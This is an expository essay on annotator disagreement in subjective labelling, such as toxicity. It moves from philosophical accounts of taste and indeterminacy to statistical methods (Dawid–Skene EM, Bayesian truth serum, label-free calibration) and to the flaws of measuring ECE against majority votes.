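In his essay "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757), David Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men asked to judge a barrel of wine. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, the other apart from a slight taste of iron. Everyone laughs at them until the barrel is emptied and an old key on a leather strap turns up at the bottom. Hume concluded that some people notice what most people miss. For him, the standard of taste was the joint verdict of critics with good sense, fine perception, practice, wide experience of comparing works and no prejudice. In ethics, Roderick Firth's ideal observer theory (1952) similarly holds that an act is right if a fully informed, impartial and dispassionate observer would approve of it.

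Dataset builders apply the same idea when they send disputed items to a panel of experts. On this view, a majority of annotators can be wrong, for instance when only an experienced moderator recognises a coded insult. The model's probability then refers to the panel's verdict, which the crowd's votes do not determine. If each of three moderators independently has a 40% chance of calling the comment toxic, the chance that at least two of them do is 35%, even though 60% of ordinary annotators call it toxic.

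Experts are hard to identify without already knowing the right answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists factors that make someone more likely to judge correctly, such as evidence, time, attention and freedom from bias. These help us pick good judges of a maths problem, where we can check the answers, but for toxicity we may end up choosing the judges whose verdicts we like. Hume admitted that good critics can differ because of their temperaments or the customs of their age and country, without either being at fault. He wrote that a reader's favourite author might be Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and we have no standard of taste for deciding which preference is right.

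Doctors with the same training can disagree too. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses software that identifies plasma cells in bone marrow to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The World Health Organization's 2022 criteria require at least 10% of the cells to be clonal plasma cells (copies of one abnormal cell). Suppose a count of 500 cells finds 47 clear examples and 6 disputed ones. Leaving out the disputed cells gives 9.4%, and including them gives 10.6%, so a few borderline judgements can decide whether the patient meets the criterion.

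Gitau argues that when two specialists disagree about such a cell, they are applying slightly different versions of a standard that their profession has never fully written down, so neither is simply wrong. On this view, a correct label is one that fits the standard. This is plausible for cells whose appearance lies between two categories. But laboratories can also test for proteins that plasma cells carry on their surface, such as CD138, so some of these disputes have an answer that the microscope image does not show. For those cells, the specialists' labels are more like imperfect measurements of a fact.

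### A written rule

If a website writes down which comments it will remove as toxic, a label can count as correct when it follows from that rule. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this prescriptive annotation, in which annotators put their own opinions aside and apply one stated view. In descriptive annotation, they give their own opinions. The prescriptive approach suits companies that have to enforce a policy, such as Facebook, whose guidelines for moderators ran to 300 pages when a whistleblower shared them in 2021.

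To test how much the instructions matter, the researchers randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20 and had them all label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another received detailed guidelines and judged whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The control group answered the same question as the guideline group but received only a short definition.

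| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Detailed guidelines removed most of the disagreement. The control group, which had only the short definition, still disagreed, and tended to do so about the same posts as the group that gave personal opinions. Jigsaw's definition of toxicity is one sentence long, so annotators who use it are probably reporting their own views, even though they appear to be applying a rule. The experiment does not show that the guidelines were right about what is hateful, because people can apply a bad rule consistently. But as Röttger and colleagues point out, an advantage of a written rule is that people can read it and object to it.

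Under a clear rule, a six-to-four vote would be unlikely. If trained annotators apply the rule correctly 95% of the time and err independently, the chance that four or more of ten get a comment wrong is about one in a thousand. The thermometer calculation would still put the probability of "toxic" at 0.997, but a better explanation of the split is that the rule doesn't settle the case. Röttger and colleagues likewise treat disagreement in prescriptive annotation as a reason to check whether annotators misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need improvement. Whoever is responsible for the rule can fill any gap, and one answer then becomes correct that wasn't before.

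Knowing what the annotators relied on helps to find the gap. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally record only their labels and proposes that they also report which guidelines they applied. For instance, if the four dissenters all cite an exception for quotations, the rule's author knows which sentence to rewrite.

Röttger and colleagues note, however, that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that annotators' biases can persist despite explicit guidance. *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) says that prescriptive datasets have no uncertainty in their labels by definition. That describes an ideal, since annotators with detailed guidelines still disagreed more than 6% of the time in Röttger and colleagues' experiment.

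### Truth from a perspective

When two people disagree about whether sardines are tasty, we do not usually assume that one of them has made a mistake. Kölbel's *Faultless Disagreement* (2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one where one person believes a claim, another believes its negation, and neither has made a mistake. Kölbel gives a simple proof that this is impossible. Suppose Ann believes that a comment is toxic and Ben believes that it is not. The comment is either toxic or not, so one of them believes something untrue. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

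One might accept the proof but add that neither of them did anything they should have avoided. On this view, both read the comment carefully and reasoned well, but one was unlucky. Kölbel finds this puzzling, because it means a flawless way of forming judgements about taste can lead people to a false conclusion even when they have all the evidence.

Another response is that Ann and Ben are talking about different things. Ann means that she finds the comment toxic, Ben means that he doesn't, and both are right. But then they no longer disagree. This view also has trouble explaining what people say when they change their minds. Kölbel imagines thinking on Monday that Matisse is a better painter than Picasso, and giving up this belief by Wednesday after looking at more paintings. On Wednesday he would say that his earlier belief was false, but that he did prefer Matisse at the time. He could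 not consistently say this if the earlier belief had been about his preference. An annotator who changes a label on a second reading may likewise think "I was wrong about that comment", and not just "I feel differently now".

Kölbel's own solution is to make truth relative to a perspective. On this view, it is a mistake to believe something that isn't true from your own perspective, so Ann and Ben can contradict each other without either being at fault. Peter Lasersohn and John MacFarlane have developed related theories of words such as "tasty" and "fun". In Lasersohn's theory, the truth of "this is fun" depends on a judge as well as the state of the world, and in MacFarlane's it depends on the standards of whoever is assessing the claim.

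These theories still allow for errors. Someone who has forgotten what an actress looked like can be wrong about whether she was prettier than another actress, even by their own standards. Annotators in the VariErr study likewise rejected some of their own labels. For a question such as how many chairs are in a room, the answer is the same from every perspective, so disagreement does imply that someone is wrong.

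*The Semantic Significance of Faultless Disagreement* notes that philosophers have used faultless disagreement as evidence both for and against relativism, realism and the view that taste claims are about the speaker. *The nature of disagreement* (2021) argues that relativist theories do not fit the empirical evidence, and explains disputes about taste as clashes between incompatible preferences.

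If truth is relative, a probability is incomplete until we say whose perspective it applies to. "Toxic" is probably true from Ann's perspective and false from Ben's. A model would have to take both the person and the comment as input, and its figure of 0.6 would make sense only for someone it knew nothing else about. Relativism also leaves open which subjects it applies to. Few people who object to a racist insult would accept that those who see nothing wrong with it are equally right. We need an ethical argument to decide whether toxicity is more like the taste of sardines or the number of chairs.

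### Nothing beyond the responses

The most economical answer is that there is no correct label, only people who respond in different ways. A model's probability is then about how the next annotator drawn from a given population will respond. In Baan and colleagues' notation, the aim is

$$\Pr(Y = k \mid X = x) = f(k; x) \quad \text{for every label } k$$

for each comment $x$ separately, where $Y$ is now the label that a randomly chosen person would give. Six votes out of ten and 60 out of 100 both suggest a probability of about 0.6. We can check this figure by asking more people, which would not work for a hidden fact.

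Baan and colleagues point out that researchers often describe calibration in language that fits two different events. If a model gives 70% probability to "an event", the event may be that its prediction is correct, or that a person would choose that label. The difference matters when a model assigns a comment 0.5 probability each for "toxic" and "not toxic". It may have learned that people are evenly divided on such comments, or it may have learned nothing about them. Baan and colleagues recommend using the model's probabilities to represent variation among people, and a separate method, such as a second model that predicts errors, to represent uncertainty about the prediction itself.

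The relativist also expects six people to say "toxic" and four to say "not toxic", but thinks each of them has said something true or false. If only the responses count, a misclick counts as much as a considered opinion unless we exclude it, and to exclude it we need some idea of what a mistake is. The correct probability also depends on which population we choose. If 90% of a population sees no problem with a racist insult, the correct probability of "toxic" for that population is 0.1, even if we object to their attitude.

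### Belief without a determinate answer

Suppose it is indeterminate whether a comment is toxic, meaning that neither answer is determinately right. We can still ask how strongly to believe that it is toxic. Several philosophers have argued that the obvious answer, 0.5 or 0.6, confuses indeterminacy with ignorance. Someone unsure how a coin landed thinks there is an answer they don't know, whereas someone who considers a comment borderline may think there is nothing more to know.

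Field proposes that our degree of belief in a claim should equal our probability that it is determinately true:

$$Q(A) = P(\text{determinately } A)$$

If we are 30% sure that a comment is determinately toxic, 20% sure that it is determinately not toxic, and 50% sure that it is borderline, then we should believe "toxic" to degree 0.3 and "not toxic" to degree 0.2. These add up to 0.5, and the missing 0.5 is our confidence that there is no determinate answer. Field still assigns degree 1 to "the comment is either toxic or not toxic", because he keeps classical logic and changes only the rules for degrees of belief. In a later paper, *No fact of the matter*, he argues for giving up the law that every claim is either true or has a true negation.

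Stephen Schiffer distinguishes two kinds of partial belief, one for uncertainty and one for the ambivalence we feel about borderline cases. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, illustrates the difference with two coins. If we half-believe that one coin will land heads and half-believe that the other will land tails, our degree of belief that both will happen should be 0.25. But if one coin is borderline shiny and the other is borderline old, it seems reasonable to half-believe the combined claim that the first is shiny and the second is old. Combining claims lowers our degree of belief when we are uncertain, but does not seem to when we are ambivalent.

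MacFarlane likes the idea but shows that Schiffer's rules produce odd results. His example is about two men's heights, but it also works with comments. Suppose two comments are borderline toxic, one slightly worse than the other. We believe to degree 0.5 that the worse one is toxic and to degree 0.4 that the milder one is. Under Schiffer's rules, a claim of the form "A and B" gets the lower of the two degrees. We should therefore believe to degree 0.4 that both are toxic, and also to degree 0.4 that the milder one is toxic and the worse one is not, even though the milder one can't be toxic unless the worse one is. MacFarlane also constructs a case in which degrees of belief that should add up to 1 add up to 0.97.

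Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, calls each way of making a vague word precise a sharpening. Every sharpening of "toxic" must classify the clear cases correctly, but sharpenings can differ on borderline ones. A claim is determinately true if it is true on all sharpenings, and the share on which it is true can serve as its degree of truth. In Williams's model, a person has a separate degree of belief for each sharpening and does not average them. If the person knows a comment is borderline, their degree of belief that it is toxic is 1 on some sharpenings and 0 on others. If they have to act, Williams suggests choosing at random, giving each action a probability equal to the share of sharpenings that favour it.

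Williams's *Classicism and Indeterminacy* contains a principle that sets the degree of belief in a claim to the average of its truth values across possible scenarios, weighted by how likely we think each scenario is. If truth comes in degrees, this principle makes 0.6 a sensible degree of belief in a claim that is 0.6 true.

To compare the theories, suppose that a comment is toxic on 60% of the sharpenings of "toxic" if its author was sincere, and clearly not toxic if the author was quoting someone else. The table shows the degrees of belief for a person who knows that the author was sincere, and for one who considers the two possibilities equally likely.

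| Theory | Known to be sincere: "toxic", "not toxic" | Perhaps a quotation: "toxic", "not toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| Field | 0, 0 | 0, 0.5 |
| Schiffer | Ambivalence of 0.6, 0.4 | Ambivalence of 0.3, 0.2 and ordinary belief of 0, 0.5 |
| Degrees of truth | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Williams's sharpenings | 1, 0 on some and 0, 1 on others | 0.5, 0.5 on some and 0, 1 on others |

The row for degrees of truth looks most like a classifier's output, but Santorio and Williams (2022) present an argument that challenges it in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*. It seems reasonable that anyone certain that a comment is toxic should also be certain that it is determinately toxic. If we learned that the comment is toxic, we would then be certain of both. It follows, with standard assumptions about learning, that our present belief in "determinately toxic" must be at least as strong as our belief in "toxic".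 But if we are certain that the comment is borderline, our belief in "determinately toxic" is 0, so our belief in "toxic" must also be 0.

Santorio and Williams interpret Field as saying that we should give no credence to indeterminate claims, but they find this implausible as a general rule. Some philosophers think it is indeterminate whether a person will catch a train this afternoon, and it would be strange to give no credence to the claim that they will. One of the premises that lead to Field's answer must therefore be wrong, and Santorio and Williams consider whether it is the standard account of learning. Because there is no agreed degree of belief for an indeterminate claim, we cannot assume that when 60% of annotators call a comment toxic, 0.6 is also the right degree of belief that it is toxic. The two are equal if truth comes in degrees and each annotator's use of "toxic" counts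 as one equally weighted sharpening, or way of making the word precise. But some votes are slips or misreadings, which do not correspond to any reasonable meaning of "toxic".

### Does calibration apply?

A belief can be calibrated only if there is an outcome to compare it with. If someone follows Field and gives 0 to both "toxic" and "not toxic" for a comment known to be borderline, no such outcome exists. But the next annotator will still choose a label, and the same person can be 60% confident that it will be "toxic". This is an ordinary probability that we can test. It is consistent with giving 0 to both labels because it is about the annotator's choice, not the comment itself.

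Calibration can sometimes apply to indeterminate claims. Williams imagines a word, "hails", that is indeterminate between "heads" and "tails". We should be 50% confident that a fair coin will land hails, because this is right on either meaning. Over many tosses, about half will land hails whichever meaning we choose, so the forecast is calibrated on both.

The share of comments that count as toxic usually depends on what we mean by "toxic". Suppose a model gives each of 100 comments a probability of 0.6, and 40 of them are toxic in a strict sense and 75 in a loose sense. The model's probability matches neither frequency, and no single probability for the whole group could match both. The model could report 0.40 for the strict sense and 0.75 for the loose one, and we could check each number separately, but someone would first have to write rules defining the two senses.

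### Which answer suits which task?

The hidden-fact reading is appropriate when an investigation could in principle settle the question. A biopsy or a patient's later history can show whether many suspicious skin lesions were cancerous, even if the doctors who examined the photographs disagreed. When even the best tests leave a lesion between two diagnostic categories, the experts' verdict is a better target. Whether there is a hidden fact can also depend on how the task is worded. The author of a sentence may be able to say which emotion they felt, but which emotion the sentence conveys depends on its readers, so the distribution of their responses is a reasonable answer.

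Annotators often disagree about entailment because a sentence has several meanings. Once somebody has fixed the meaning and said how strictly to interpret "follows from", there may be a single correct label. Without those decisions, the distribution of labels shows how people understand the sentence. Helpfulness depends on what the person who asked the question wanted, so that person's view matters more than the majority view of strangers. For toxicity, predicting how a website's readers will react requires the distribution of their responses, while enforcing the website's policy requires a written rule.

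Whether a biopsy could settle a diagnosis is a factual question, but it is partly a value judgement who should write a website's rules, whose perspective should count and who qualifies as an expert on insults. Collecting more votes doesn't settle these judgements, and treating toxicity as a hidden fact doesn't avoid them. With 60 votes against 40, the calculation gives odds of 23 million to one that the 40 dissenters are wrong, but only because the model is built on the assumption that one side must be wrong.

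## Can a hidden right answer be recovered from the judges alone?

The figure of 0.845 for six "toxic" votes out of ten assumes that each annotator is right 70% of the time. Normally we would measure an annotator's accuracy with an answer key. If each comment has a right answer but nobody can look it up, the problem seems circular, because we need the right answers to measure the annotators' accuracy, and we need their accuracy to work out the right answers.

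Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the right answers and the judges' error rates together. Their problem came from medicine, where patient records contain errors and the true response is often unavailable. According to the manual of Stan, a statistical programming language, the "raters" in their model can also be diagnostic tests.

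### Estimating reliability without an answer key

The model has three sets of unknowns. Each item $i$ has a true class. Each class $c$ has a prevalence $\mu_c$, the share of items that belong to it. Each annotator $r$ has a confusion matrix, whose entry $\pi_r[c, o]$ is the probability that the annotator answers $o$ when the true class is $c$. A strict annotator and a lenient one can have the same overall accuracy but very different matrices.

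The calculation alternates between two steps. If we knew the prevalences and the confusion matrices, Bayes' rule would give the probability $\gamma_{ic}$ that item $i$ belongs to class $c$, given the answers $y_{ir}$:

$$\gamma_{ic} = \frac{\mu_c \prod_r \pi_r[c, y_{ir}]}{\sum_{c'} \mu_{c'} \prod_r \pi_r[c', y_{ir}]}$$

And if we knew these probabilities, we could estimate the prevalences and the matrices by counting, with each item counted as partly belonging to each class:

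$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \gamma_{ic}, \qquad \pi_r[c, o] = \frac{\sum_{i:\, y_{ir} = o} \gamma_{ic}}{\sum_i \gamma_{ic}}$$

The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm starts with a guess, usually the vote shares, and repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. Here is one round for three annotators and six invented comments, where T means "toxic" and N "not toxic".

| Comment | Ann | Ben | Carla | Starting guess (vote share) | Probability of "toxic" after one round |
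|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T | T | T | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | T | T | N | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| 3 | T | N | T | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| 4 | N | N | T | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 5 | N | N | N | 0 | 0.02 |
| 6 | N | N | N | 0 | 0.02 |

The starting guesses add up to 2.67 toxic comments out of six, so the prevalence of "toxic" is 0.444. Ann called the first three comments toxic, and their guesses add up to 2.33. Her estimated chance of recognising a toxic comment is therefore 2.33/2.67 = 0.875. The same counting gives the rest:

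| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "toxic" when the comment is toxic | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.75 |
| Says "toxic" when it is not | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

For comment 2, we multiply the prevalence of each class by the probability of each vote given that class. This gives 0.444 × 0.875 × 0.625 × 0.25 = 0.0608 if the comment is toxic and 0.556 × 0.20 × 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.0078 if it is not. The probability of "toxic" is therefore 0.0608/(0.0608 + 0.0078) = 0.89. Comment 3 has the same vote share, but its probability is only 0.78 because its second "toxic" vote comes from Carla, who seems to use the label too freely.

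In later rounds, the estimate of Ann's accuracy keeps rising towards 100% because she is never in the minority, and the hidden labels end up identical to her votes. Six comments are far too few to justify such confidence in her. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) prevents such extreme estimates by adding priors, which work like a few imaginary votes of every kind.

Bonagiri and colleagues use Dawid and Skene's model to rank AI systems by human ratings of their answers. They score each answer by its probability of being correct, so an answer with a 0.78 chance adds 0.78 of a point to its system's score. People usually use the model to pick the most likely class for each answer instead, and in simulations with known true labels, that gave more accurate scores. But on MT-Bench, a collection of human judgements of chatbot answers in which annotators were unanimous only 17%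 of the time, keeping the probabilities produced the rankings that changed least when the researchers left out some annotators. Stable rankings can still be wrong, and there was no answer key to check these against. On a dataset with 78% unanimity, all methods gave the same ranking.

### Shared mistakes

The model assumes that each item has one true class and that an annotator is equally likely to go wrong on every item of that class, so no toxic comment is harder to recognise than another. It also needs annotators who are mostly better than chance, because the votes would fit equally well if all the hidden labels were reversed and everyone were usually wrong. Only the starting guess leads the calculation to the solution in which annotators are usually right.

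The most fragile assumption is conditional independence, which means that annotators' mistakes are independent of one another once we know an item's true class. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla call a comment toxic whenever it contains a swear word. This rule is right for 80% of toxic comments and 80% of the others. Dora and Emil read carefully, and each is right 90% of the time, with independent mistakes. Ann, Ben and Carla always agree, and the model fits that agreement best by treating the presence of a swear word as the true class.

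| | Real accuracy | Accuracy estimated from the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Ann, Ben, Carla | 80% | 100% |
| Dora, Emil | 90% | 74% |

The 74% is how often Dora agrees with the shortcut (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). A manager who used these estimates to decide whom to keep would dismiss the two best annotators. Collecting more comments would make the estimates more precise but would not correct them.

Language models that act as judges do share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, label 1,000 items from ChaosNLI. A model's label counted as an error if it differed from the majority of the 100 human annotators. The average correlation $\bar\phi$ between two models' errors was 0.391, and a standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would be worth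 as much as the $k = 9$ real ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With the same correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391). All nine models agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of those, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Dawid and Skene's method matched the human majority on 70.7% of the items, slightly less often than a majority vote among the models (72.0%). On a related task with two labels, it did slightly better (89.5%) than the majority vote (88.7%).

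Some of these "errors" may be reasonable interpretations that the models share, because ChaosNLI consists of items on which people disagree. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of the human annotators chose the same label.

More checks do not necessarily help establish whether a label is correct. Suppose a reviewer approves a correct label with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.3. Each independent approval triples the odds that the label is correct, so ten approvals multiply them by 59,049. But if all the reviewers share a bias that makes them approve this particular wrong label with probability 0.9 too, the ten approvals should not change the odds. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) prove in *JABER* that a method that assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident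 in a wrong label when reviewers share such a bias.

Yang and colleagues therefore track two explanations of repeated approval, that the label is correct and that a shared bias favours it. They also work out when it is better to ask for a new label than to have another reviewer approve or reject the existing one. When shared bias made repeated checks unreliable, their method reduced the expected cost of errors and checks by 4.65% on average, compared with a method that estimated correctness and bias separately. *CARE* (2026) also models hidden factors that influence all judges, such as a preference for long or formal answers. Both methods need some information from outside the votes. Yang and colleagues' method must be given the probability of each response with and without the bias. If a statistical model finds two hidden factors behind a set of ratings, someone still has to work out which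 is quality and which is length.

### Combining probabilities

Judges can also report probabilities, which say more than votes. Suppose two calibrated judges have independent evidence about a comment, toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common, and both judges say 0.8. Each of them has found evidence that makes "toxic" four times as likely as "not toxic". Together, the evidence makes it 16 times as likely, so the right combination is 16/17, or 0.94. Their average is only 0.8. In general, if the judges' odds are $o_1$ and $o_2$ and the odds before any evidence are $o_0$, the combined odds are

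$$o = \frac{o_1 \, o_2}{o_0}$$

We divide by $o_0$ because both judges have already taken it into account, and it would otherwise be counted twice. If only 8% of comments are toxic, two reports of 0.8 combine to 0.995, since each judge must have had strong evidence to get from 0.08 to 0.8. If 80% of comments are toxic, they combine to 0.8, because neither judge has learned anything from the comment that changes the odds. If both judges relied on the same evidence, the answer is 0.8 whatever the base rate. We can't tell which answer is right from the two reports alone.

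Philosophers discuss a similar choice when they ask how to respond when an equally competent person disagrees with us. Lam (2013), in *Calibrated probabilities and the epistemology of disagreement*, compared giving both opinions equal weight with keeping one's own. Equal weighting generally makes people less reliable as measured by calibration, but always makes them more reliable as measured by the Brier score.

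For example, suppose the two judges each report only 0.8 or 0.2, and toxic and non-toxic comments are equally common. Both report 0.8 for 34% of comments and 0.2 for another 34%, and they disagree about the remaining 32%.

| Forecast | Both say 0.8 | They disagree | Both say 0.2 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge alone | 0.8 | 0.8 or 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.160 |
| Average | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.131 |
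| Combined odds | 0.94 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.118 |

When both judges say 0.8, the comment is toxic 94% of the time, so the average is underconfident. But the average also separates doubtful comments from clearer ones, which a single judge can't do. This raises resolution from 0.090 to 0.132, while miscalibration adds only 0.014 to the Brier score. The average's Brier score can't be worse than the judges' mean Brier score, because the squared error of an average is never larger than the average of the squared errors. If we had an answer key, we could correct the average by replacing 0.8 with 0.94, but without one we have to know how the judges' evidence is related.

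*Resolving Peer Disagreements Through Imprecise Probabilities*, by Elkin and Wheeler, argues that equally competent people with the same evidence should settle on a probability within the range of their opinions. It criticises an example in which a doctor who is 97% sure of a dosage becomes more confident on learning that a colleague is 96% sure. An answer of 0.94 appears to break this principle, but the formula doesn't apply to people with the same evidence. Annotators who read the same comment share only some of their evidence, because they see the same text but bring different knowledge to it, such as whether a phrase is an insult in a particular community.

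Elkin and Wheeler also object to averaging. In their example, one meteorologist gives rain a probability of 0.40 and a biased coin a 0.2 chance of landing heads, and another gives 0.55 and 0.6. Both think the coin has nothing to do with the weather. If they average their probabilities for every combination of outcomes, "rain and heads" gets 0.205, but if the two were independent it would get 0.19, the product of the averages for rain and heads. The averaged forecast implies that the coin toss helps to predict rain, which neither meteorologist believes. Elkin and Wheeler suggest keeping a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

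### Asking people to predict each other's answers

More information about the judges can help when votes and confidence are not enough. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and for the percentage of others who will give each answer. It scores the prediction by its accuracy. An answer $k$ earns

$$\log \frac{\text{actual share of answer } k}{\text{average predicted share of answer } k}$$

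where the average is a geometric mean. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and everyone predicted 75%, each "toxic" answer earns log(0.60/0.75) = −0.22, and each "not toxic" answer earns log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47.

The scoring method is meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. Finding a comment toxic is slight evidence that others will too, so annotators who find it toxic should predict a higher share of "toxic" answers than those who don't. They should therefore also expect their own answer to be more common than the group predicts. Prelec proved that honest answers earn the highest expected score for people who think that everyone else is honest and makes ideal predictions from shared background beliefs. This works for opinions as well as facts, so a high score does not by itself show that an answer is true.

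Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, used the same two questions to look for the truth. Most people they asked thought the capital of Pennsylvania was Philadelphia, but it is Harrisburg. Suppose 90% of people would say "yes" if Philadelphia were the capital, and 60% would say "yes" if it weren't. People who know these percentages, but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, will predict a "yes" share between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, so "no" gets more votes than people predicted. The method picks this "surprisingly popular" answer.

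Prelec and colleagues prove that no method using only votes and confidence can always find the right answer, even with ideal respondents. They construct two cases, named after real questions about state capitals, with identical votes and confidence but different right answers. The average predictions in this table follow from their numbers.

| | Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania? | Is Columbia the capital of South Carolina? |
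|---|---|---|
| Share who vote "yes" | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "yes" voters | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of "no" voters | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the "yes" share | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |
| Right answer | No | Yes |

For ideal respondents, the surprisingly popular answer is always the best one given their combined evidence. The proof assumes a very large group of people who share background beliefs, know how votes would be distributed if each answer were true, and apply Bayes' rule correctly. It also assumes that their private evidence is independent once the true answer is fixed. The same assumption caused problems for Dawid and Skene, but a common misconception causes less error here if enough people know about it, because they allow for it when predicting how others will vote.

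Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 yes-or-no items about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21% fewer errors than majority vote overall, 48% fewer on state capitals and 14% fewer on general knowledge. On the 290 items where people also gave their confidence, it made 24% fewer errors than confidence-weighted votes. The art prices show how the method can overrule a majority. A typical art professional had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The professionals knew that most works are cheap, and a majority vote counts that shared knowledge once for each person.

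All these questions had answers the researchers could look up. Even the skin lesions, which 25 dermatologists judged from photographs, had all been biopsied. For toxicity, the method would still produce an answer. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic, but on average the annotators predict that 75% will, the surprisingly popular answer is "not toxic". The minority may have noticed something the majority missed, or the annotators may have different standards and overestimate how many others share the stricter one. In the second case, the result reflects how well they know each other's opinions.

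### Using a weaker model as a reference

We can sometimes improve a model without labels if we trust another model's calibration. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a strong model whose probabilities are poor and a weaker reference model that is calibrated. In the paper's example, the strong model gives an investment a 10% chance of doubling in half of all cases and a 70% chance in the other half, for an average of 40%. The reference model always gives 50%. If the reference model is calibrated, half of the investments double, so we know without seeing any outcomes that some of the strong model's probabilities must be wrong.

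Two models are mutually calibrated if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated. The investment models are not, because no set of investments can double both 40% and 50% of the time. Kong and colleagues prove that there is a correction that could improve the strong model and cannot make it worse, if and only if the two models are not mutually calibrated. Their method finds the smallest change that removes the contradiction, as measured by the chosen proper scoring rule. For the Brier score, it moves the strong model's forecasts from 10% and 70% to 20% and 80%.

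This change lowers the Brier score by exactly 0.01 for any true rates in the two groups that average 50%. If the true rates are 20% and 80%, the score falls from 0.17 to 0.16. If both are 50%, so that the strong model's distinction between the groups is worthless, the score falls from 0.35 to 0.34.

If the strong model had instead predicted 30% and 70%, its average would be 50%, and the two models would be mutually calibrated. But the true rates could still be 50% and 50%, or even 70% and 30%. Mutual calibration means only that both models could be right, so comparing them can't reveal errors like these.

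Kong and colleagues tested the method on three open language models with about eight billion parameters. The strong model was the version trained to follow instructions, and the reference was the base version from before that training, which is typically less accurate but better calibrated. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions, the method reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 12.7% to 3.5%, and accuracy stayed at about 82.5%. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, ECE fell from 25.3% to 13.4%, compared with 3.6% for ordinary temperature scaling, which uses labels. Kong and colleagues attribute the weaker result to the LLaMA base model, which gave too many low-confidence answers to be a good reference.

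The correction itself needs no labels, but we need some reason to trust the reference. Kong and colleagues suggest relying on prior knowledge of the models or checking them on a small labelled set. They mention subjective annotation as a future application. For that, we would first have to decide whether the reference should be calibrated to majority labels or to vote shares.

### Can agreement show that there is a fact?

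If five astrologers who trained at the same school sorted couples into "compatible" and "incompatible" by star sign, they would agree almost perfectly, and Dawid and Skene's method would estimate very low error rates. The hidden class it found would be real in the sense that the astrologers all respond to the same table of star signs, but we couldn't conclude that the table has anything to do with whether couples get on.

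Agresti (1992), in *Modeling Patterns of Agreement and Disagreement*, describes hidden classes as clusters of subjects (the items being rated) that have the same "true" rating; the quotation marks are Agresti's. Items in a cluster tend to get similar answers. This may be because they share the property we asked about, but it may also be because they contain swear words or because the annotators learned the same rule.

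We can partly test the statistical model if there are enough annotators. With two classes and three annotators, there are eight possible patterns of votes, whose frequencies give us seven independent numbers. The model also has seven unknowns (one prevalence and two error rates for each annotator), so no data are left over to test it. With four annotators, there are 15 numbers and nine unknowns, so we can check the fit. A bad fit would suggest that annotators share some mistakes or that some items are harder than others, though we wouldn't know which annotators to trust. A good fit would mean that two classes are enough to explain the votes, though those classes might not match the right answers.

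Disagreement doesn't rule out a fact either, as the skin lesions show. To learn whether judges are tracking a fact, we need evidence from outside their judgements, such as a biopsy, a later event or a record of what the author meant. Hume's two wine tasters would both have been outvoted, and only the key in the barrel showed that they were right.

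## What goes wrong when calibration is measured against the majority vote?

If votes alone cannot show which answer is right, researchers usually treat the majority label as correct and measure calibration against it. This causes problems even for a model that predicts exactly what share of annotators would choose each label. No model could better predict how people will respond, so it should score perfectly on a good measure of calibration, but Baan and colleagues show that it scores poorly on ECE.

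### The perfect model

The label with the most votes is also the one to which this model gives the highest probability. Its prediction therefore always matches the majority label, and its accuracy is 1. But its confidence equals the majority's share of the votes, which is below 1 whenever anybody disagrees. ECE is the gap between accuracy and confidence, so it treats the disagreement as the model's error. Here are three comments on which annotators disagree to different degrees:

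| Share of votes for the majority label | Perfect model's confidence | Matches the majority label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | Yes | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | 0.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | Yes | 0.4 |

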